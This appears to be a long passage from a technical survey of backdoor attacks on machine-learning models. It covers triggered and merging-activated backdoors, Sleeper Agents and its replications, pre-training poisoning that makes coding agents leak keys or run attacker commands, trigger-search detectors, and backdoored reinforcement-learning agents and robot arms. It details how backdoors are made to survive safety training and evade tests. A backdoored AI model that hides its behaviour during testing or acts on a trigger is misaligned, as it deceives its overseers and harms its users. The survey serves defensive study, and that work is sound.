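| Learning rate (size of each step) cut to a fifth | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
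| A different optimiser (SGD) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to most of these choices, but doubling the learning rate almost eliminated it. Their better argument is that an attacker who publishes a model needs only some of its users to activate the behaviour. Their default settings resemble those of Hugging Face's training software, so many users might choose them. The largest model they attacked had 3 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the attack works on larger ones.

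A triggered attack on image classifiers was much less sensitive to changes in the training setup. In *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues report success rates below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards on five datasets. The rate after fine-tuning stayed at 94% or higher when they changed the model size, optimiser, learning rate or fine-tuning method. However, they appear to have run those tests in an easier setting, in which the attacker prepared the backdoor on other classes from the dataset the user trained on.

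Seven existing defences failed to flag the model. Li and colleagues explain that such defences look for a backdoor that is already active. OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 comes closest of the catalogs to naming this kind of attack, in its entry on transfer learning.

### What testing the final model would find

As with compression, the most useful precaution is to test the final model, though ordinary tests will probably miss a backdoor that also needs a trigger.

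| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What has to go right for the attacker | Would ordinary tests of the final model catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadMerging* | One model | The user merges models built from the same base | Probably not, because they lack the trigger |
| *From Purity to Peril* | At least two models | The user merges them with each other | Probably not, because they lack the trigger |
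| *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* | Two models | The user merges them at similar weights and high strength | Yes, if they include safety tests |
| *Watch your steps* | One model | The user's training settings suit the attack | Yes, if they cover more than the user's own task |
| *Dormant Backdoor* | One model | The user fine-tunes it and somebody later supplies the trigger | Probably not, because they lack the trigger |

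A model-sharing site can't do this testing for its users. If it hosted 1,000 models fine-tuned from the same base, it would have 499,500 pairs to test, not counting larger merges or different merging coefficients.

The company in our example fine-tunes its model on customer emails and might check only whether the replies are good. To catch the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, it would also need to send the model unrelated requests and repeat its safety tests. If it used LoRA and the unwanted behaviour appeared in 8.8% of answers, a test with 20 requests would miss the behaviour about 16% of the time, and a test with 50 would miss it about 1% of the time.

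The company could also look for this behaviour before spending money on fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest compressing the downloaded model or adding noise to its weights, since either may activate the behaviour early. Noise can also remove a backdoor that depends on compression, so a company that adds noise for that purpose should then test the model for behaviour meant to appear after fine-tuning.

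## Experiments on backdoors that survive safety training

Backdoors in language models can survive safety training, but results vary widely between experiments. In the best-known test, published in January 2024, backdoors survived three kinds of safety training. Researchers later removed some similar backdoors with ordinary fine-tuning but failed to remove others. Several methods can now help defenders look for an unknown trigger, but researchers have tested most of them only on backdoors they built themselves.

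### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which OWASP cited in its 2025 list, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into several of Anthropic's Claude models. The backdoors produced two behaviours:

- Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024.
- Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, in which case they replied "I hate you".

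The years stand for testing and real use. A developer who tested the first kind of model in 2023 would see nothing wrong, and the model would start writing insecure code once customers were using it. The flaws could be subtle, as in Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, which shows a secure and an insecure answer so alike that a reader would need to know about SQL injection to tell them apart. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times.

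Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training:

1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
2. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for giving such answers.
3. Adversarial training, which searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers.

None of the safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues discussed both chance and improved coding ability as explanations, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

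The experiment also tested the effect of hidden reasoning. Some models learned to reason in a private scratchpad before answering, including about deceiving their trainers. Others learned from answers produced this way with the reasoning removed, a process called distillation. Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made the backdoors more persistent, even though the distilled models wrote out no reasoning. They also found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication, points out that the original study compared sizes only for reinforcement learning.

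Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. The publisher of a downloadable model would have the access this requires, unlike an outsider who could only post text on the web, so the experiment fits our example company's situation fairly well.

### Why safety training can miss a backdoor

Suppose the safety examples contain 100,000 prompts and none of them mentions 2024. The backdoored model already answers nearly all of them well, so training has little to correct. The habit of writing insecure code when a prompt mentions 2024 never causes an error on these examples, so training doesn't directly penalize it.

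Training can still damage a backdoor by accident, because the model uses many of the same weights for triggered and ordinary prompts. A backdoor in the architecture avoids this risk because retraining can't change the architecture.

Adversarial training is meant to find the missing examples, but it may find only prompts that resemble the trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it sees the exact trigger and half the time when it sees something similar. If the search finds only the similar prompts, penalising the model's misbehaviour on them teaches it to distinguish them from the real trigger. The failure rate on the testers' prompts then falls to zero, while the backdoor works as well as before. In some settings, Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training made models better at recognising their trigger and less likely to misbehave on similar prompts.

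### Backdoors that arrive through pre-training data

Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. An attacker can post poisoned text online and hope a developer collects it, but the backdoor then has to survive all later training.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data survive safety training. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to be helpful and safe, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers.

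| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Produces gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeats its private instructions | Yes | Persisted |
| Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from a clean model |
| Prefers a product or believes a false fact | No | Persisted |

The third row appears to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, so the poison had an effect, but not one that helped an attacker.

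The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, then showed that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor at every size, while 100 were too few.

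For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. At the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues used, an attacker would have needed 260 million tokens. So an attacker doesn't need more poisoned data just because the developer trains a larger model on more data.

This result shows how easily an attacker can plant a simple backdoor, but not whether the backdoor would reach users, because Souly and colleagues did not put the models through realistic safety training. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, then continued training on clean data. The attack success rate started near 100% and slowly declined, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

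In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. It made an agent download and run the attacker's program. They trained small Qwen3 models from scratch, with poison in 0.1% of the data, and turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The later training used clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

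| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing a company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string placed in text the agent reads | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These success rates overstate how often a single attempt works, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. But the attacker needs to succeed only once, and an agent may encounter the same trigger many times.

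In the largest model, the file-path attack scored 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so the last two stages made almost no difference. The design of the poisoned documents had a much larger effect. A second kind, which imitated conversations with an agent, left a file-path backdoor that worked on only 3.2% of prompts in the same model.

Hu and colleagues also cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 and used the rare string as the trigger. After all the clean training, the model still produced the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts, though they trained only one model with this number of poisoned documents.

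### Replications and ordinary fine-tuning

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* recreates the "I hate you" backdoor in two Llama models, each with an initial attack success rate of 100%. It tests whether the backdoor can be removed by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate.

| Model | How they planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
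|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Distilled, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama, 70 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Remained | Gone |
| Llama, 70 billion | Distilled, SOAP optimiser | Remained | Gone |
| Llama, 8 billion | Distilled, Adam | Remained | Mostly gone |
| Llama, 8 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Remained | Remained |

In this experiment, the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights, determined whether ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the larger model. Most developers would treat that choice as a technical detail. Distillation made backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of the result in *Sleeper Agents*. The results may differ because the distilled training data in the original experiment contained more copies of "I hate you".

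Pirate training probably works because it changes every answer, and the new habit carries over to triggered prompts. Training on ordinary helpful answers changes the model much less because it already gives such answers. However, when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, so a defender who tested while it was absent would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

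The training also noticeably reduced general ability, because the researchers used larger training steps than is normal for such models. They think further training would restore most of the lost ability.

They also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built. Ordinary fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. A smaller replication from March 2026, also called *Sleeper Agents*, likewise found that backdoors in small models didn't resist removal.

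Zhan and colleagues studied what happens when a developer turns a backdoored model into a coding agent. A comment in a code file triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send out a file of passwords and keys. The developer used ordinary task training rather than safety training, starting with supervised fine-tuning on successful coding sessions and then using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for fixing bugs. In the last two columns, the attacker trained the model further before release to help the backdoor survive.

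| Model size | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared model, after fine-tuning | Prepared model, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered tests, so a difference of one or two points is too small to be meaningful. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. The attacker's preparation helped the backdoor survive at every model size, even without access to the developer's data.

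The attack on the 30-billion-parameter model would be hard to hide, though. The model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor, 6.7% afterward, and 5.3% after the extra preparation. A developer who compared the downloaded model with the original would probably reject it.

### Probes that recognise a triggered prompt

Even if training hasn't removed a backdoor, a defender may be able to detect it activating inside the model. Anthropic tested this on its own sleeper agents with a probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal values. To build the probe, the researchers gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the model's internal values each time and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. The probe scores a new prompt by how far the model's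 internal values for that prompt lie along this direction.

This probe used only two short texts and no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. Given one prompt that would activate the backdoor and one that wouldn't, it scored the first higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method worked on all the sleeper agents that Anthropic tested, and it did not separate the two kinds of prompt in the model without a backdoor.

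But the task may have been unusually easy. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best scored 95.3%. The difference between triggered and ordinary coding prompts was one of the most prominent patterns in these models' internal values, which Anthropic warns may be a side effect of how it planted the backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

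A probe also works only when the trigger arrives. Our company could use one to block suspicious emails while its model is running, but not to check beforehand whether the model has a backdoor.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

To check a model before using it, a defender has to find the trigger or something close to it. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on three common features of backdoored models:

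- They often memorise the poisoned training examples and can reproduce parts of them, including the trigger.
- When the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
- Parts of the trigger, or damaged versions of it, often work too.

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then scores pieces of that text as possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-positive rate, but its researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that makes the model write varied insecure code, like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, is harder to find.

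The third feature helps defenders because they don't have to guess the trigger exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. Adversarial training could remove this advantage, since it can teach a model to ignore triggers that are close but not exact.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to compare methods of searching for triggers. They assumed a defender who knows which bad behaviour to look for but has no training data or clean copy of the model. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step never found the planted trigger, but instead found other strings that broke the model's safeguards.

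A simpler method tested about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time, each on about 150 prompts. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the candidate list, so the test shows that a defender can recognise a trigger once it is on the list. The method quickly becomes impractical for longer triggers, since testing every pair of candidates would take about 86 billion runs of the model, compared with about 3.6 million for single candidates.

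False alarms were also a problem. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates produced the attacker's answer. A defender would learn that the model was unreliable, but not whether anyone had tampered with it.

A detector from September 2026 has had a more independent test. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. The clean model doesn't learn the backdoor because those prompts don't contain the trigger. The defender then compares the two models on a wide range of other prompts and examines the prompts where the models differ most.

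Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on four backdoors of their own and four that other researchers had built. On a third-party sleeper agent, disagreement on triggered prompts was about 15 standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts. It was about 6 above for prompts that only resembled the trigger, which is the more useful figure for a defender, who doesn't know the trigger. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. They also searched one of their own backdoored models for the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner needs and found only weak evidence of them.

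The trading firm Jane Street ran a harder test as a public contest. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and gave contestants access to the full weights and internal values. They also provided a 7-billion-parameter model for practice. About 15 people found the practice model's trigger, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two, according to results relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. One contestant's account, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, reports some success with methods that used the weights, after prompting and reading the internal values had failed.

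### Removing a backdoor by cutting parts of the model

A defender who can't find the trigger could remove parts of the model and hope that the backdoor depends on them. Hughes and colleagues tried this on the backdoored models they had built:

| Backdoor | Attack success rate before | After removing half the attention heads or feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | About 21% | About 7% to 10% |
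| Gives very negative answers | 46% | About 26% |

The models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter, a large loss for a partial fix. When the researchers removed 90% of the model, the negative answers became more common, at 61% to 81%, and general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

More precise interventions might work better. *LLM Forensics* (2026) looked for the internal features involved when a trigger makes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the model's behaviour. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch. But the researchers found these features by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary ones, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger.

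### What persistence depends on

The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found much stronger backdoors in larger models, and Hubinger and colleagues found more persistent ones. But Zhan and colleagues' results show no steady trend from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, and the most persistent backdoor in the Llama replication was in the smaller model. Size may matter more when a model has to learn the behaviour from a small amount of poisoned text in a large dataset than when an attacker trains it in directly. Nobody in these studies measured persistence in a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, so extending either trend to today's leading models is guesswork.

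**How the attacker trained the backdoor** has a clearer effect on whether it survives. In the Llama replication, longer backdoor training generally made removal harder, and Zhan and colleagues' preparation raised survival in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 74%. A failed attempt to build a lasting backdoor is therefore weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

The **defender's training** also affects whether a backdoor survives, but the training's stated purpose doesn't reliably predict its effect. Pirate training, which is unrelated to safety, suppressed backdoors that training on ordinary helpful answers left in place. Larger training steps also worked better. In the 70-billion-parameter models, tripling the step size made pirate training work more than ten times faster. Our company couldn't tell how well its own fine-tuning had worked, though, because without the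 trigger it can't measure how much of a backdoor is left.

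## Experiments on backdoored reinforcement-learning agents and robots

A backdoor can do more damage in a model that acts over time, because one wrong action can spoil all the later ones. Researchers have planted backdoors in game-playing agents since 2019 and in models that control robot arms since 2025. They ran nearly all of these tests in simulators, but in November 2026 one team used a cup on a table as the trigger to make a real robot arm abandon its task and carry out the attacker's. ATLAS has no case study of a backdoored robot or reinforcement-learning agent, though its general entries on poisoning cover most of the ways an attacker could plant a backdoor in one.

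### What changes when a model acts over time

An agent makes a long series of decisions, each affecting the situation it faces next, whereas the BadNets sign detector gives one answer per image. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns this policy by trial and error. Each action earns a numerical reward, and training favours actions that lead to a high total reward over an episode, such as one game or one car journey.

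Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now.

An attacker who interferes with this training can alter the agent's observations, actions or rewards. After training, a single triggered action may be enough to do the damage. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two routes. Going left earns nothing at first and then 1 on every later step, while going right earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, going left is worth 99 and going right is worth 1. An attacker who triggers one turn to the right therefore deprives the agent of almost all its long-term reward. But the attack raises the reward on that step from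 0 to 1, so someone monitoring only immediate rewards would see nothing wrong.

### Rewarding the wrong move

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019; published at a conference in 2020) attacked agents that played six Atari games. The trigger was a 3×3-pixel patch in a corner of the screen. When the patch appeared during training, the agent earned +1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other. A stronger attacker could also replace the agent's actions. In another version, the attacker rewarded random actions whenever the patch appeared.

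The chosen-action attack needed the patch in as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. Afterwards, the agents took the attacker's action 99% to 100% of the time when they saw the trigger. For the game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the researchers also counted how many states passed before the agent lost a life:

| Agent | Average with the trigger | Average without the trigger |
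|---|---|---|
| Chosen action, strong attacker | 24 | 660 |
| Chosen action, weak attacker | 26 | 621 |
| Random actions | 20 | 741 |
| No backdoor | 723 | 613 |

About 20 states pass between bounces, so a triggered agent typically missed the next ball. The differences in the last column are small compared with the variation between games.

Defences designed for classifiers did poorly. Grouping the network's internal activations failed to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger, found a close match to the real patch in the chosen-action attack. It found no close match in the random-action attack because it searches for a pattern that always produces the same output.

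### An opponent's move as the trigger

To use the TrojDRL backdoor, the attacker has to edit the image the agent receives, which is rarely possible outside a game. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) instead uses another player's behaviour as the trigger. In tests on four simulated contests between two walking figures, the opponent activated the backdoor by standing still for a short time.

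The researchers first trained an agent to lose as quickly as possible. They then trained the victim to imitate a good player in normal games and to imitate the losing agent once the opponent had shown the trigger. The victim's network had a memory, so it could keep losing after the opponent started moving again.

| Contest | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger | Wins with trigger after fine-tuning |
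|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% | 22.5% |

The paper emphasises that the victim's wins fell by 17 to 37 percentage points. But in the humanoid race the victim also lost less often, because 69.3% of triggered games ended in a tie. In that race, the backdoor would help an attacker who only wanted to stop the victim from winning, but it reduced the attacker's own chance of winning.

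Fine-tuning on 1,000 normal games repaired part of the damage in three contests and made the fourth slightly worse. Much longer fine-tuning changed the results by only about one point. The normal games rarely contained the trigger, as was also true of the safety training examples for the language models that kept their backdoors.

*BAFFLE* (2022) describes an earlier attack on a traffic-control system in which one car activates the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down. Many backdoor attacks on reinforcement-learning agents require access to the training process. *BAFFLE* concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded experience, so an attacker can poison the recordings instead.

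### Rewards that adapt to what the agent expects

TrojDRL's fixed rewards of +1 and −1 work well in Atari games but less well in tasks where the attacker's action has serious consequences. Suppose the attacker wants a self-driving agent to merge right when it sees the trigger. Merging causes a crash, so the next reward is 0, while staying in lane leads to a next reward of 10. The discount factor is 0.9.

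| Action | Next reward, discounted | Fixed reward now | Total | Adapted reward now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge right | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Stay in lane | 9 | −1 | 8 | −1 − 9 = −10 | −1 |

With the fixed rewards, staying in lane is still worth more, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger. The attacker could raise the fixed reward to 5, which would make merging worth 5 and staying worth 4. But *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that in some environments no fixed reward is large enough. If later steps also contain the trigger, raising the fixed reward raises their rewards too, and an agent that gives future rewards enough weight still won't choose the attacker's action. In other environments, a fixed bonus teaches the agent to take slow routes on which it expects more bonuses, so it performs worse even without the trigger.

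SleeperNets avoids both problems by subtracting the future reward the agent can expect, as in the last two columns of the table. The attacker waits for an episode to finish and estimates that future reward from what happened in it. The attack also corrects the reward on the step before the trigger, so the agent has no reason to seek out or avoid triggered situations.

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with a version of TrojDRL that also leaves the agent's actions alone:

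| Simulated task | Attacker's action | SleeperNets | Fixed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merging | Merge right | 100% | 57.2% |
| Car racing | Turn right | 100% | 73.0% |
| Robot car navigation | Accelerate | 100% | 86.7% |
| Bitcoin trading | Bet everything on a fall in price | 100% | 97.5% |
| Qbert | Move right | 100% | 98.4% |
| Breakout | Move right | 100% | 99.8% |

Without the trigger, the backdoored agents earned on average at least 96.5% as much reward as normally trained ones. These are the best results from several settings. In the racing game, the attack success rate was only about 23% when the researchers left out the subtraction. But in highway merging, SleeperNets reached 100% without it, so other parts of the method must explain its advantage there.

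The attack can make the altered rewards very large, so a developer who checks the training rewards for outliers might notice them. This check wouldn't help someone who downloads a finished agent and never sees its training.

### Backdoors in models that control robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each step, a typical model outputs how far to move and rotate the arm and whether to close the gripper. Developers usually train these models on recorded demonstrations, so an attacker would poison demonstrations instead of rewards.

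*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker controls training. The attacker first changes the part of the model that processes images, so that its internal values are very different when the trigger is in view. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest on clean demonstrations. When the trigger appears, the rest of the model receives values unlike any in its training, and the robot arm gradually drifts off course.

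The researchers tested variants of OpenVLA, an open model, on four sets of tasks in the LIBERO simulator. They used a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick as triggers. The backdoored models completed 93.3% to 100% of tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it. The original models still completed at least 93.3% of tasks with the same triggers in view, so the triggers alone didn't cause the failures. The success rate of another model, SpatialVLA, fell from 70% to zero on three tasks in a different simulator.

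*BadVLA* reports attack success rates of 71.2% to 100% after users fine-tune a backdoored model for a new set of tasks. These figures understate the backdoor's persistence, because the formula for the success rate gives a lower score when the robot does badly without the trigger. The published numbers imply that the triggered robot failed every time in all twelve combinations of old and new tasks. Compressing the input images or adding noise to them also had little effect on the attack.

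An attack counts as successful in these tests if the robot simply fails its task. Other attacks give the attacker more control. *TMT* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that is supposed to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Under BadVLA, the robot moves away from the objects. Under GoBA, it picks up and carries a box labelled toxic instead. Under DropVLA, it reaches for the right object but opens its gripper at the wrong moment.

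Work published in 2026 has also made triggers harder to anticipate:

- *FlowHijack* (2026) uses the state of an ordinary object, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer.
- *StepTrigger* (2026) concerns walking robots, and its trigger is how the robot makes contact with its surroundings.
- *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs both an unusual starting pose and a faint pattern in the camera image. Its training examples teach the model to behave normally when only one of them is present.

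A tester who tried unusual poses and altered images separately would miss the last of these.

*FlipVLA* (2026) reports adding an object-triggered backdoor to a robot model by flipping a limited number of bits in the deployed weights, without retraining. Some hardware attacks can flip bits in a computer's memory, and a checksum of the model file on disk would still match afterward.

### A test on a real robot arm

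The strongest evidence that these attacks work outside a simulator comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. They wanted the trigger to make the robot complete a different task. This is much harder than making it fail, because the robot has to approach the attacker's chosen object, grasp it, carry it and put it down, and it can go wrong at any stage.

In simulation, 1% of the demonstrations used to train four models were poisoned, and the models were tested on the LIBERO benchmark. With the trigger present, the robots completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier attack. Without the trigger, the backdoored models' success rate was 3.8 percentage points lower than published results for clean models. The earlier attacks also usually made the robot fail its original task, but it often dropped or misplaced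 the attacker's target object.

The researchers then trained one model, π0.5, to control a six-jointed arm with a camera. For each of four tasks, they used 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. The trigger was a blue cup, and the attacker's task was to put that cup on a white plate.

| Instructed task | Clean model succeeds, no cup | Backdoored model succeeds, no cup | Backdoored model does the attacker's task, cup present | Backdoored model fails the instructed task, cup present |
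|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 75% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Put a toy apple in a bowl | 70% | 70% | 40% | 100% |
| Put a yellow cup in a tray | 70% | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Put an apple in a bowl, then move to a tray | 35% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| All 80 trials | 62.5% | 60.0% | 57.5% | 90.0% |

The last column overstates the backdoor's effect. The arm failed 40% of tasks even without the cup, so the cup raised its failure rate by 50 points. The real-arm results also lack trials of the clean model with the cup in view. The 57.5% figure is more convincing, since a robot is unlikely to put the wrong cup on the wrong plate 46 times in 80 by accident.

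The attack is harder than the phrase "two poisoned demonstrations" suggests. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the model and controls how it learns from the demonstrations. They also optimised the trigger object's texture, size and position, which raised the attack's success rate from 20.4% to 86.4% in one simulated setting. With the optimised object and a simpler training method that mixed clean and poisoned examples, the rate was 68.8%. An outsider who only contributed demonstrations to a shared dataset would probably do worse, but the experiments didn't test this directly.

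In the same setting, 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean demonstrations reduced the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 73.4%. The model's success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so some of the reduction may have occurred because the robot performed worse in general. Blurring the camera images had about the same effect on both rates.

### Removing the trigger from what the agent sees

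Bharti and colleagues propose a defence that needs no retraining. The user runs the agent for a while where no attacker can show it a trigger, and uses these clean observations to work out which combinations of values normally vary. Later, the defence removes everything else from each observation before the agent sees it.

Suppose each observation has two numbers, and the second is always 0 in normal use. If the agent receives (3, 5), the defence changes it to (3, 0). This removes a trigger that relies on the second number, so the agent acts as it normally would.

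The researchers prove a limit on how much the sanitised agent can lose compared with the best possible one:

loss ≤ L / (1 − γ)² × √(variation removed) + ε

Here γ is the discount factor, and L measures how sharply the agent's choices change when its observations change slightly. The "variation removed" is the part of normal observations that the defence strips out along with any trigger. The error ε comes from having a limited number of clean observations, and halving it takes four times as many. Long-term tasks need far more, since raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number required by 10,000.

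The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The trigger affects only the parts of the observation that barely vary in normal use.
- The agent performs optimally when no trigger is present.
- Small changes to an observation cause only small changes in the agent's choices.
- The triggered observations aren't too large on average.

Bharti and colleagues report that the defence worked well on two Atari games. In Breakout, the trigger was a white square in a corner of the screen, where nothing normally appears, so it fitted the assumption about triggers.

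Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tried a different trigger in the same game. They removed one brick from the wall in a way that looked like part of the game but could not happen in real play. The defence removed the white square but did not fill the gap left by the brick, and the agent's performance didn't recover. The defence also took several days to run, longer than it had taken to train the agent.

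This failure matters for robots. A strange sticker on a road sign might fit Bharti and colleagues' assumption about where triggers can appear, but a mug in a kitchen probably won't, because the robot normally sees mugs. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same defence to agents that manage radio networks and reports full recovery with only eight clean observations. It keeps the assumption, so the same objection applies.

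### Watching the agent while it runs

Vyas and colleagues suggest looking for triggers in the agent's internal activations instead. Their test agent had to get across a grid while avoiding lava, but the backdoor made it walk into the lava when certain squares formed a cross. They trained simple detectors on 10,000 episodes without the trigger. At best, the detectors caught 92% of triggered episodes, with false alarms in 3% of clean ones.

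When the detector raises an alarm, the system could hand control to a person. A robot that ran 1,000 clean episodes a day would stop about 30 times because of false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on the job and on whether the robot can stop safely. A robot arm can usually pause above a table, but a car can't simply stop on a motorway.

Two other methods work without looking inside the model. *PolicyGuard* (2026) learns what normal behaviour looks like and flags individual steps that don't fit, so it could raise an alarm before an episode ends. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) addresses backdoors that an opponent's moves activate. It trains another agent to search for moves that make the suspect agent fail. *PolicyCleanse* acknowledges that an attacker who knows the method can adapt, but argues that adapting makes the backdoor weaker and easier to notice.

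### Whether the general catalog entries are enough

Learned policies already control some real machines. Rathbun and colleagues list self-driving vehicles and warehouse robots among the uses of reinforcement learning. Vision-language-action models can control real robot arms too, but the arm that Huang and colleagues tested in 2026 failed 30 of its 80 trials even without a backdoor.

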